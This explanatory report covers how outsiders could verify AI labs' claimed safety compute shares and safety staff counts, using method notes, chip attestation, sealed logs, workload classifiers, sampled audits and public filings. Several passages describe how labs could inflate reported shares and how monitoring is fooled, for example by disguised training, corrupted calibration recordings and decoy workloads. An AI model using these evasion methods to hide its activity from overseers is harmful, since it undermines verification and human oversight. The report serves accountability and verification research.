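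Even the 6 percent depends on the total. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers. If research took two thirds of the compute in that July week, the safety jobs were about 4 percent of everything Anthropic ran. (Turning the share into dollars takes further assumptions.)

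### One pool of chips

The registration statement that Anthropic filed in October describes compute in much broader terms. Gan reports that Anthropic divides its fungible pool there among research, model development, serving customers and internal use. Safety is not a separate category and presumably falls under research and model development, so the 6 percent can't be checked against the filing's description.

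Anthropic can measure a safety share even with a common pool of chips, because the software that assigns jobs to chips can record each one. But no particular group of chips is reserved for safety, so the share depends on the jobs run that week and can change as soon as a large training run starts. An outsider therefore can't check the share by counting machines and has to rely on job records and their labels.

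Pooling also makes a promise like OpenAI's harder to trace. Once a company mixes the chips it had in 2023 with those it has bought since, nobody can identify the fifth it set aside. The company has to convert the promise into a number of chip-hours and keep a running count of how many it has delivered.

### How a lab can inflate its share

A lab can greatly increase the share of compute it claims to spend on safety without falsifying the record of any job. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 units of compute for research in an average week, where a unit is a thousand hours on its newest type of chip. Projects that serve only safety use 40 of those units, or 4 percent.

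The lab begins by choosing a week when safety's share is high. Just before a launch, the safety testers are busy and the big training run is over, so safety takes 64 of 800 units of computing power, or 8 percent. Readers can check whether a launch fell near the dates, but a figure for the whole quarter, or for a week that an outsider picked at random, would be better. Anthropic published its July figure of 6 percent two months afterwards, so in principle it could have compared several weeks first. There is no sign that it did, and a company looking for a flattering week would probably have wanted a higher figure.

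Next the lab shrinks the total. It used 300 of the 800 units to prepare its next model, and it now counts these as "product development". That leaves 64 units out of 500, or 12.8 percent. Honest companies also have to choose a total. In Dean and Larsen's example of the disclosure they would like companies to publish, capability research takes 64 percent of all compute, other research 4 percent and safeguard classifiers another 4 percent. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If the other research counts as safety work, a company with those numbers could correctly report a safety share of 4 percent of all its compute, or 6 percent of its research compute. If it added the classifiers, it could report 8 percent of all compute, or 11 percent of research and classifiers together.

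The lab can also relabel existing work. It already spends 36 units a week checking whether its model gives wrong answers or stops halfway through a task. Moving these tests into the safety category brings the safety total to 100 units out of 500, or 20 percent, though only a database entry has changed. The best way to catch this is to ask which label the same project had three months earlier.

Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape a limit. The simplest one they consider counts everything an AI company does as capability research. Companies can't get around that definition, but it would reduce every safety share to zero, so measuring safety work requires a rule for what to include. Westover and Sheffield also treat jobs that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense for slowing AI progress, where the large jobs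 matter most, but less sense for measuring a safety share of a few percent, which many small jobs could easily change.

The lab's fourth move is to report plain chip-hours instead of converting all its hours to the newest type of chip. Suppose the safety jobs run on older chips that do half as much work per hour. The 100 units of safety work then become 200,000 hours, while the other 400 units remain 400,000 hours. Safety's share rises from 20 percent to 33 percent, although the safety staff have gained no computing power. The report about OpenAI's oldest hardware matters for the same reason, since 1 percent of a company's chips may be much less than 1 percent of its compute. No conversion ratio is perfect, because an old chip might run a small model at half the speed of a new one and be almost useless for a very large model.

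Finally, the lab counts as safety work some projects that also advance capability. It uses 120 units, all on new chips, to train its model to follow instructions more faithfully, which makes the model safer and easier to sell. With these units included, the lab reports 320,000 safety hours out of 600,000, or 53 percent. Projects that served only safety took 8 percent of its research compute that week.

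Gan points out that legitimate safety research can advance capability, so it would be wrong to treat all mixed work as a trick. The company could publish its safety share with and without mixed work, which in this example would be 53 and 33 percent. Readers would then see how much the share depends on whether mixed work is counted.

A company can also report the compute it allocated to safety instead of the compute that safety work used. The two differ if a team can't use its full allocation, perhaps because its jobs wait behind more urgent ones. Refused requests for extra compute are useful evidence because they show the team would have used more.

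Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using compute outside their own systems and mislabeling capability research. They think either can distort a disclosure without an explicit lie, and recommend that companies state outright that they do neither. They estimate that a strengthened audit could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if the company tried hard to get around it. That would be accurate enough to check capability research, which takes up nearly two thirds of the compute in their example. But if they mean 6 percent of all compute, the possible error is larger than the entire safety share in the same example. Any law that set a minimum safety share would face this problem, and would give companies more reason to inflate the share they report.

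### The minimum method note

A company that publishes a safety share should publish a method note with it. A page or two is enough, provided that it covers the following:

- The exact dates, the reason for choosing them, and the average for the surrounding quarter. "13 to 20 July" could be seven days or eight.
- The total in chip-hours, with a list of what it leaves out. The list should cover customer use, idle chips (spares, machines under repair, racks not yet in service) and compute that other companies run on the developer's behalf.
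- The rule for what counts as safety, with separate figures for work that serves only safety, mixed work, and classifiers.
- How the company labelled the jobs: whether a person or a model did it, whether before or after the job ran, how much compute has no label, and how often a second reviewer disagreed.
- The conversion ratios between types of chip, and how much of the safety work ran on each type.
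- Whether the figure counts compute used or compute allocated.
- Any change to the rules since the last figure, with the old figure recalculated under the new rules.
- Short descriptions of a random sample of the safety projects, and the name of whoever checked the records.

A company that promises a future share also needs to state the total it is promising a share of, in chip-hours, and the amount due each year. If OpenAI's 2023 announcement had included those two numbers, it would have only one row in the table above.

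If a tenth of the compute in the safety category did not belong there, a random sample of 30 projects, the size Dean and Larsen suggest, would miss the problem only about 4 percent of the time. So if all 30 projects belong in the category, that is good evidence that less than a tenth of the safety figure is wrong, which for Anthropic's 6 percent means an error of less than 0.6 percentage points. To rule out errors of 1 percent with similar confidence, the company would need to describe about 300 projects.

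A sample only works if the descriptions are accurate. An auditor can check them against the job logs. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, these logs would record who owned each research job, which chips it ran on and when, and the code and data it used. Because the logs also come from the company, some researchers want the chips themselves to generate proof of what they ran.

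## Proving by technical means what the chips were used for

Most methods for proving what AI chips did come from arms control research on how governments that distrust each other could enforce a limit on training powerful AI models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early and detailed design, which much later work builds on, for inspectors looking for a large hidden training run. When someone checks a safety share, the company has reported the work openly, and the doubt is about how much of it there was and whether it was for safety. The same tools can help check the amount.

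Suppose a lab owns 10,000 chips and claims that 8 percent of its compute in a 90-day quarter went to safety research. Its job logs cover 20 million chip-hours, of which 1.6 million are labeled as safety. Proving that claim by technical means takes five linked steps.

| Link | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Delivery records and inspections | The most chip-hours the lab could have used | The inspectors and the chipmaker's sales records |
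| Chip identity | A secret key inside each chip | A signature that only this chip can produce | The chipmaker |
| Signed record of the code | The program, its settings and its data | A signed fingerprint of what the chip loaded | The chipmaker, and whoever guards the chip against tampering |
| Sealed log | Fingerprints, times and labels for every job | A record that the lab can't change later | Whoever holds the sealed copy |
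| Re-running | A random sample of jobs, with their files | A match or a mismatch with the logged results | Whoever controls the computers that do the checking |

### From a chip to a claim

Counting the chips limits how much use the lab can leave out of its logs. Ten thousand chips could run for a total of 21.6 million hours in 90 days, so 1.6 million hours are missing from the logs. The chips may have been idle or under repair, but even if all the missing hours went to capability research, the safety share would only fall from 8 to 7.4 percent. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start counting immediately by visiting data centres and installing cameras. A chip could also prove its rough location remotely by how quickly it answers servers around the world, but this method would probably need better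 protection against tampering.

A chip signs a message with its private key, a secret number stored inside it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A thief who extracts the private key can imitate the chip from anywhere.

The signed record of the code depends on confidential computing, a feature of some Nvidia chips that runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. Before the program starts, the hardware computes and signs its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the program. An auditor can then compare this hash with that of the program the lab says it ran. A lab may use the same training software for safety and capability research, so the signed record also has to include hashes of the settings and the data.

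Shavit warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections, although most such attacks leave damage that an inspector would notice. A lab that rents its chips doesn't have that access, so attestation is stronger for rented chips, provided the cloud company is independent of the lab.

A log is useful only if the lab can't rewrite it. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software pauses at random moments, computes a hash of the part of the model in its memory, and stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a trusted server. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days. That is enough to catch a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but a safety experiment on ten chips for an hour would have only a 4 percent chance of leaving a trace. To verify a safety share made up of many small jobs, the log would need an entry for every job.

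In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting the recording device outside the chips. Taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would compute hashes of all data that enters or leaves. An auditor could later demand the original data for any hash and check that the two match. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would not reveal a hidden job whose results stayed inside the building.

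For a safety share, the sealed entry should also contain the workload label, which the lab enters before the job starts. If the lab relabels the job when preparing its public figures, the two labels will differ, but comparing them won't reveal a label that was wrong from the start.

### Re-running a sample of the work

A sealed log can still contain false entries, so an auditor needs to repeat some of the work. For training, Shavit proposes that the lab keep a transcript containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved along the way. The auditor restarts training from one saved copy, continues to the point where the lab saved the next, and compares the result with the lab's copy. Tiny hardware variations prevent an exact match, so the auditor has to accept small differences.

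Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test that needs less compute. A model fits data unusually well just after training on them, so the auditor can check whether each saved copy shows this effect for the data it was supposedly just trained on. In experiments on small language models, their methods caught every attack known from earlier research on such proofs, using as little as 1.3 percent of the compute of the original training run. They say the methods are not provably robust, so a new attack may defeat them.

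Much safety work is inference, which means running a finished model, for example to ask it thousands of dangerous questions. Repeating the same inference can give different results. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers. They found that if the lab and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, more than 98 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words) match. Their test could detect almost without error, within 300 tokens, whether the lab had secretly used a cheaper, compressed version of the model. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different chips.

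Re-running the model takes far less computing than producing a mathematical proof that the lab ran it correctly. According to figures cited by Karvonen and colleagues, a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days.

Re-running a job also lets the auditor estimate how many chip-hours it should take. A lab that ran its safety jobs wastefully would have a higher safety share without doing more research, and the auditor could not detect this from the log alone.

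So far, the whole chain exists only as designs and small pilots. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with the method of Karvonen and colleagues on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team attacks verification systems and publishes the results, including failures. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, recommend that the US government and industry build a complete data centre of this kind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expected that cheats could probably get around methods based on chips and monitoring devices until research made substantial progress.

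### How far automatic classification gets

An auditor could try to infer the type of work from the chips' behaviour instead of from logs. This is called workload classification, and researchers have mostly used it to tell training from inference. Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could probably already recognise large training and inference jobs, and estimate how many operations each job used, from data they already collect. The companies could not check the code or the training data without looking at them directly. Their records give an outsider a useful check on a lab's total compute, the denominator of its safety share, because they don't come from the lab.

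Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, classified jobs using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Taking the readings once a second did not measurably slow the chips. Across nine types of chip, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook about 3 percent of other jobs for training. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training, accuracy fell to 43 percent on the hardest disguise that was new to the classifier.

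The owner's software controls those readings and could fake them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around a chip's power cable. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, though on only one chip. Disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The best disguise fooled the classifier 12 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the model, until they added a rule that looked for one characteristic dip in power.

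Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a chip draws during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On one chip, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the operator can corrupt the first recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the recording that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without any warning.

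False positives can also be deliberate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a 2026 paper on site-wide power use, tested five kinds of non-training work, and all of them scored as training. One was a decoy that alternated between computing and communicating in the same rhythm as a training run.

These methods could support a claim like OpenAI's that it had paused training for two weeks, since any training on the monitored chips would contradict it. They would help less with Anthropic's delay, which affected only the pretraining of one new model. Anthropic could keep training other models, so an auditor would have to look for one very large run among many smaller ones.

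### What the records can't settle

Classifying a chip's workload doesn't show whether the work was for safety. A lab could train a model one day to refuse requests for help with biological weapons and the next day to write better code, with the same program, chips, hours and power use. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can also look the same as answering customers' questions.

A complete set of signed records would distinguish the two training runs by their data, but somebody would still have to read the data and decide what each run was for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that would issue signed receipts for work on AI chips. The same problem applies to its receipts, since either a program has to translate them into the claim the outsider cares about or a person has to analyse them. Baker and colleagues likewise treat writing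 a good rule as an unsolved problem, separate from checking that someone has followed it.

If a lab and its auditor agree in advance that a particular set of tests for dangerous behaviour counts as safety research, the auditor can recognise those tests by their hashes and count the hours automatically. This works for standard tests that a lab runs many times, but new research uses new code, and somebody has to judge whether it counts.

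Another option is a rule that doesn't depend on the purpose of the research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) predicts that regulators will struggle to judge purpose, because companies know more about their research. It proposes counting compute as safety compute if the company publishes the code and results, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would only have to check that the work is public. However, companies might keep their best methods out of published safety experiments, which would make the research less useful. The figure would also include published capability research, so it would not measure safety work alone.

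### A sampled audit of the labels

Where people do have to judge the labels, they can't read every job, but a random sample will do. Suppose 5 percent of the jobs with a safety label don't deserve it. One random draw misses them with probability 0.95, and *n* draws all miss them with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor wants that probability to be no more than 0.05, which requires

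> n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

so the auditor has to draw 59 jobs. The number is the same whether the lab ran ten thousand jobs or a million. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for their sealed network records, where 3,200 random checks would detect misreporting of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence.

If all 59 sampled labels are sound, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of all the labels are false. If one of the 59 is false, the auditor can only say that fewer than about 8 percent are. To allow for one false label and still support the 5 percent figure, the auditor has to plan for 93 draws from the start. These numbers assume that the auditor recognises every false label. An auditor who misses half of them needs 119 draws with no false labels found to support the same figure.

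The auditor should sample chip-hours instead of jobs, because jobs vary widely in size. Suppose the 1.6 million safety hours in the example come from 990 small jobs of 1,000 chip-hours each and ten large ones of 61,000 each, and the large ones are all actually capability research. The large jobs are only 1 percent of the jobs but used 38 percent of the compute. If every job were equally likely to be drawn, 59 draws would miss all ten large jobs more than half the time. If the auditor instead numbers the chip-hours from 1 to 1.6 million, picks 59 numbers at random and looks up the job behind each, at least one large job is almost certain to appear. A job that comes up more than once counts as a draw each time.

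Weighting also lets the auditor apply the result directly to the lab's claim. If all 59 draws are sound, probably fewer than 80,000 of the 1.6 million safety hours are false, and removing them would lower the 8 percent share by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The lab has to seal its labels before the draw, or it could correct the ones the auditor is about to read. Neither side should choose the random numbers alone. For the same reason, the device from Cankaya and colleagues uses a coin-flip protocol that lets two parties who distrust each other generate random numbers together.

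The formula treats every label as true or false, but many are disputable. Suppose none of the 59 sampled labels is plainly false, but two reviewers disagree about 12 of them, such as the label on a job that trained a model to follow instructions more closely. About a fifth of the safety compute is in dispute. The lab's safety share is 8 percent if all the disputed compute counts and about 6.4 percent if none does. Because the sample is small, the lower figure could be anywhere from about 5.4 to 7 percent. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not resolve the reviewers' disagreement. They need a rule for mixed work before the draw, such as Dean and Larsen's, which counts it all as capability research. Without one, the auditor should publish both figures and describe the disputed jobs.

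### Checking without giving away secrets

To judge a job, an auditor may need to see its code, data and results. These are among a lab's most valuable secrets, and the files of a safety test may include instructions for causing harm. Shavit suggests that the lab first hand over only hashes of the files. Later it would bring the files to a small cluster of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The checks would run there, and the auditor would learn only whether the files matched the hashes and passed the checks.

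This protects secrets well when the check is a calculation, such as re-running part of a training job, but judging whether a job was for safety takes someone who can read it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that an AI agent might one day read the job for the auditor and pass on only its conclusion. Until then, the practical choice is probably a human reviewer bound to secrecy, and the outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed could fill this role.

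Monitoring devices can leak secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models and even the text that users typed. So a lab would have good reason to insist on limits on what a power probe records and who keeps the recordings.

### Chips outside the count

These checks cover only the chips on the auditor's list. If the lab in the example also rented 2,500 undeclared chips and ran capability research on them all quarter, it would have used another 5.4 million chip-hours. Its safety share would be 6.3 percent instead of 8, even if every signature was valid and every label in the sample was correct.

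Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so governments could record each chip in a directory when it left the plant and update the entry whenever the chip changed hands. Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips against the directory. But by then companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. To find chips already in use, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power use, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

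An outsider can check a company more easily than a state, because a company has to buy or rent its chips from suppliers that keep their own records. Heim and colleagues recommend that cloud companies report in a standard format, so that a developer can't hide work by splitting it among several providers. Whistleblowers may be the quickest help available, since Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Running thousands of undeclared chips for a quarter would probably involve engineers, buyers and accountants, any of whom could report it.

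## Counting safety staff and safety research from outside

AI developers can't hide their staff as easily as their chips, because researchers sign papers, keep public career profiles and sometimes talk to reporters after they resign. But the largest developers avoid saying how many safety staff they have, even when asked, so most published figures are outsiders' estimates. Recent estimates for OpenAI range from 15 people to about 200.

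### What a headcount claim needs

To check a claim that some percentage of a company's staff work on safety, an outsider needs a definition of safety staff, a unit for counting them, a date, and the total staff on that date. The definition usually matters most. For example, if a company has 2,000 employees on 30 September and 300 of them have some connection to safety, counting all 300 gives 15%, while a definition that excludes some of them gives a lower figure.

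| Group | People | Share of all staff, counting this row and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on alignment and on how models work inside | 60 | 3% |
| Testers who look for dangerous abilities | 40 | 5% |
| Security staff | 80 | 9% |
| Staff who find and block abusive users | 90 | 13.5% |
| Policy staff | 30 | 15% |

The same company can truthfully report that 3 percent or 15 percent of its staff work on safety, depending on which jobs it counts. Someone worried about AI escaping human control will care mostly about the researchers and testers. Someone checking what safety costs the company needs to know which staff it would employ anyway. Every large online service needs people to block abusive users, and every company with valuable secrets needs security staff, so a large part of their pay is not an extra cost of safety. Policy staff are the most doubtful group to count, since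 some of them may spend their time arguing against safety laws.

Counting contractors can change the figure even more. If the company also pays an outside firm for 400 moderators and includes them in both its safety staff and its total staff, the safety share rises to 29 percent.

The usual unit for counting staff is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person employed full time. Two engineers who each spend half their week on safety add up to one FTE. A company that classifies people by their main job might count both engineers as safety staff, or neither.

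The date of a headcount matters because AI companies grow quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its staff within the year. If it did so without adding safety staff, their share of the company would fall by almost half.

A count of safety staff should also give the date of any transfers. In November 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of people to safety and security teams, with more than 100 others to follow. If "dozens" means about 50, the total is about 150 people. That is a little under 3 percent of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Outsiders can't tell what share of Anthropic now works on safety, because the company did not say how many people were on those teams before. Anthropic was already paying the people it moved, so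 the cost of moving them is mainly an opportunity cost.

### Names, papers and job advertisements

The most direct way to count safety staff from outside is to search career profiles for people who say they work on safety at a given company. This misses people without profiles and includes some who have left. Job titles are of limited help because several labs call most of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff".

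Another way to estimate safety staff is to count the people named on a lab's safety papers. Suppose a year's papers name 150 people, of whom 50 are outside collaborators, 40 are full-time safety researchers, and 60 are colleagues who gave about a tenth of their time. The lab's own staffing for those papers is then about 46 full-time equivalents, less than a third of the number of names. This method also misses nearly all security staff and moderators, because they rarely publish.

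With both lists, an outsider can estimate how many people are on neither. If 120 of a lab's safety staff appear as authors, 80 appear in profiles, and 40 appear on both lists, then half of the people with profiles are also authors. If authors make up half of all the safety staff as well, the total is

> 120 × 80 / 40 = 240

although the two lists together contain only 160 names. The estimate is too low if people who publish are also more likely to keep a profile, which seems probable.

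Job advertisements give a dated record of what a company wants to do next. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings and a database of AI companies' staff numbers, which can supply total headcount. Epoch AI inferred from postings for seven robotics jobs at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind that both companies were betting on robots. Outsiders could track safety jobs in the same way. But one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a company does not need to advertise when it moves its own staff, as Anthropic did in November.

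### Counting research instead of researchers

Instead of counting staff, outsiders can measure how much of a lab's published research concerns safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. An AI model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and clearly falling at Anthropic.

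Readers soon found problems. Finke had not searched a separate site where Anthropic publishes many alignment posts, so Anthropic's share was too low. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of work in the natural sciences, which makes its safety share look small beside those of labs that work mostly on language models. Finke admitted that the method gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project. The fall at Anthropic might also have nothing to do with safety research, since publishing more posts about products lowers the safety share.

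The most serious objection, which applies to every lab, is that companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it, but can often publish safety research. Suppose a lab completes 20 safety projects and 100 capability projects in a year, and publishes all 20 safety projects and ten of the capability projects. Safety makes up 67 percent of its publications but 17 percent of its projects. One reader concluded that public data can't answer Finke's question at all, which is probably right for safety's share of a lab's research. A count of safety papers alone is still a rough guide to how much safety research a lab finishes and releases.

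### Asking the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside reviewers grade nine AI companies, partly on the basis of a survey that the institute sends to the companies. The institute asks for the approximate number of full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers and engineers on teams that focus mainly on technical safety research. Its examples of this research are supervising AI on work that people can't easily check, testing for dangerous abilities, and studying the inner workings of models. It tells companies to count each person once, under their main team.

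That instruction prevents double counting but makes the unit unclear, because an engineer who spends 60 percent of the week in a safety team counts as one and an engineer who spends 40 percent there counts as zero. The companies did not answer, but their answers would still have given the best comparison available.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Of the five companies that did, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said how many safety staff it had, reporting more than ten technical staff. Its team works on immediate product safety, such as filters and preventing users from getting around a model's rules, and it listed no team for longer-term research. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four areas of work with links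 to their websites, and Meta named two teams, all without staff numbers. The institute shows no answer from Google DeepMind to the question about safety staff.

A list of teams is weak evidence of how many people work on safety, since a subteam may have three people or fifty. The companies could easily have given a total. They know who works in each team, and competitors would learn much less from a rounded figure than from a research paper.

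### Counting the whole field

Independent researchers have also tried to count everyone who works on AI safety at companies, universities and nonprofits. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that 620 full-time-equivalent staff were doing technical safety work in 2025, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. An earlier model of the field's growth had predicted 484.

The estimates for the labs are based partly on the labs' research agendas and publications, and cover teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpreting models. They leave out people who work on safety only some of the time, and a large lab may have many of them. This omission lowers the estimate for every big company, so the errors don't cancel out in the total.

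*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a newspaper column from March, used a much broader count and called its figures "a rough estimate". According to Mentat's short summary, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Mentat notes that Olson did not disclose the counting method and that "safety" could cover anything from alignment research to policy.

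Subtracting Google DeepMind's 30 from the 170 doesn't show that Anthropic had 140, because the 30 comes from a narrower count made in a different year. OpenAI's apparent growth from 15 people to 200 is probably also mostly a change of definition.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Former employees can count safety staff whom no outsider would recognise as such. The best-known such figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, and that only about 16 remained. The headline described this as "nearly half" having left.

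Goldman names eight researchers who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike, the heads of the Superalignment team. These ten, or eleven with Kokotajlo himself, account for most of the 14 departures. The names are much better evidence for the number who left than for the original total of 30 people working on AGI safety, for which Kokotajlo is the only source. The percentage who left depends on both numbers. The 14 departures would be 31 percent if the total had been 45.

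Kokotajlo had also been gone for four months when he gave the figure, so he must have learned of the later departures from the news or from friends at the company. Some people who stayed had moved to other teams, where OpenAI allowed them to continue similar projects, and whether they still count as safety staff depends on the definition. "16 of 30 left" counts only the members of the original group who stayed, not anyone OpenAI hired afterwards.

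OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of building "the most capable and safest AI systems" and would keep talking with governments and civil society. It did not dispute the figure or give its own. According to Goldman, other employees worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models, and Kokotajlo's count leaves them out.

His count of 16 in August 2024 is close to the 15 in the field-wide count a year later. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the two counts were clearly independent, but whoever made the later one could have read the Fortune story.

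### The latest figures

| Developer | Latest figure for safety staff | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 | March 2026 | Olson's estimate, definition unknown |
| Anthropic | None of its own; about 170 together with Google DeepMind | March 2026 | Remainder of Olson's total |
| Google DeepMind | 30, technical research only | 2025 | Research agendas and publications |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | March 2026 | Reported figure, cited by Mentat |
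| Z.ai | More than 10, product safety only | By June 2026 | Company's answer to the Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | None; two teams named | By June 2026 | Company's answer to the Future of Life Institute |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | None | By June 2026 | No answer to the survey |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The gap between OpenAI and xAI is more informative, because xAI would still be far behind even if a different definition multiplied its figure by ten. The Future of Life Institute separately found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

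### When AI agents do the research

Even an accurate headcount covers less of the research as AI systems take over more of it. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as before. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development.

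METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, analysing internal data from Anthropic, and interviewed its staff. As Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

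Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers. Each safety researcher directs agents that do the work of one additional person, and each capability researcher directs agents that do the work of four. Safety still has 10 percent of the staff, but only about 4 percent of the lab's work (200 of 4,700 person-equivalents). The lab could reduce safety's share this way without moving any employees, by giving its capability teams more chips to run agents on.

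Nobody has a reliable way to convert an agent's work into a number of staff, so an outsider is better off asking about compute. A safety compute share, such as Anthropic's 6 percent, can include both agents' work and people's experiments. If the job logs record who owns each job, an auditor with a dated staff list can also add up the chip-hours that each team's people and agents used. But people still have to choose the questions and judge the agents' results, and two or three safety researchers can review only so much, however many chips they have.

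## What nonprofit and public benefit corporation filings show

The public learns AI companies' staff counts and compute shares only when a company volunteers them or an outsider estimates them, but US law requires two kinds of organisation to report on their public purpose. A nonprofit files an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. A public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, must regularly give its stockholders a statement about that purpose. Most of the leading AI companies are neither. The exceptions are Anthropic, a PBC since 2021, and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a PBC that the nonprofit controls.

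| | Form 990 | Delaware benefit statement |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | At least every two years |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Stockholders, unless the company publishes it |
| Spending | Total, main programmes, grants, top pay | None required |
| Who sets the measures | The tax authority | The company's board |

An officer of the nonprofit signs Form 990 under penalty of perjury, which makes it stronger evidence than a blog post. The nonprofit must report the cost of its three largest programmes, the grants within each, the pay of its directors and best-paid staff, and its related organisations. If safety research were one of a nonprofit lab's three largest programmes, the lab would therefore have to publish what that research cost.

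### OpenAI's returns from 2016 to 2024

OpenAI kept its research inside the nonprofit until 2019. The amounts below come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the organisation's returns.

| Year | Total spending | Salaries | Donations received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $6.7 million | $13.8 million |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $14.6 million | $33.2 million |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $13.2 million | $49.9 million |
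| 2019 | $3.3 million | −$1.0 million | $33.6 million |
| 2020 | $13.0 million | $0.6 million | $2.7 million |
| 2021 | $1.4 million | $0.3 million | $3,066 |
| 2022 | $1.3 million | $0.1 million | $1,611 |
| 2023 | $2.9 million | None listed | $5.0 million |
| 2024 | $7.8 million | $12,933 | $4,433 |

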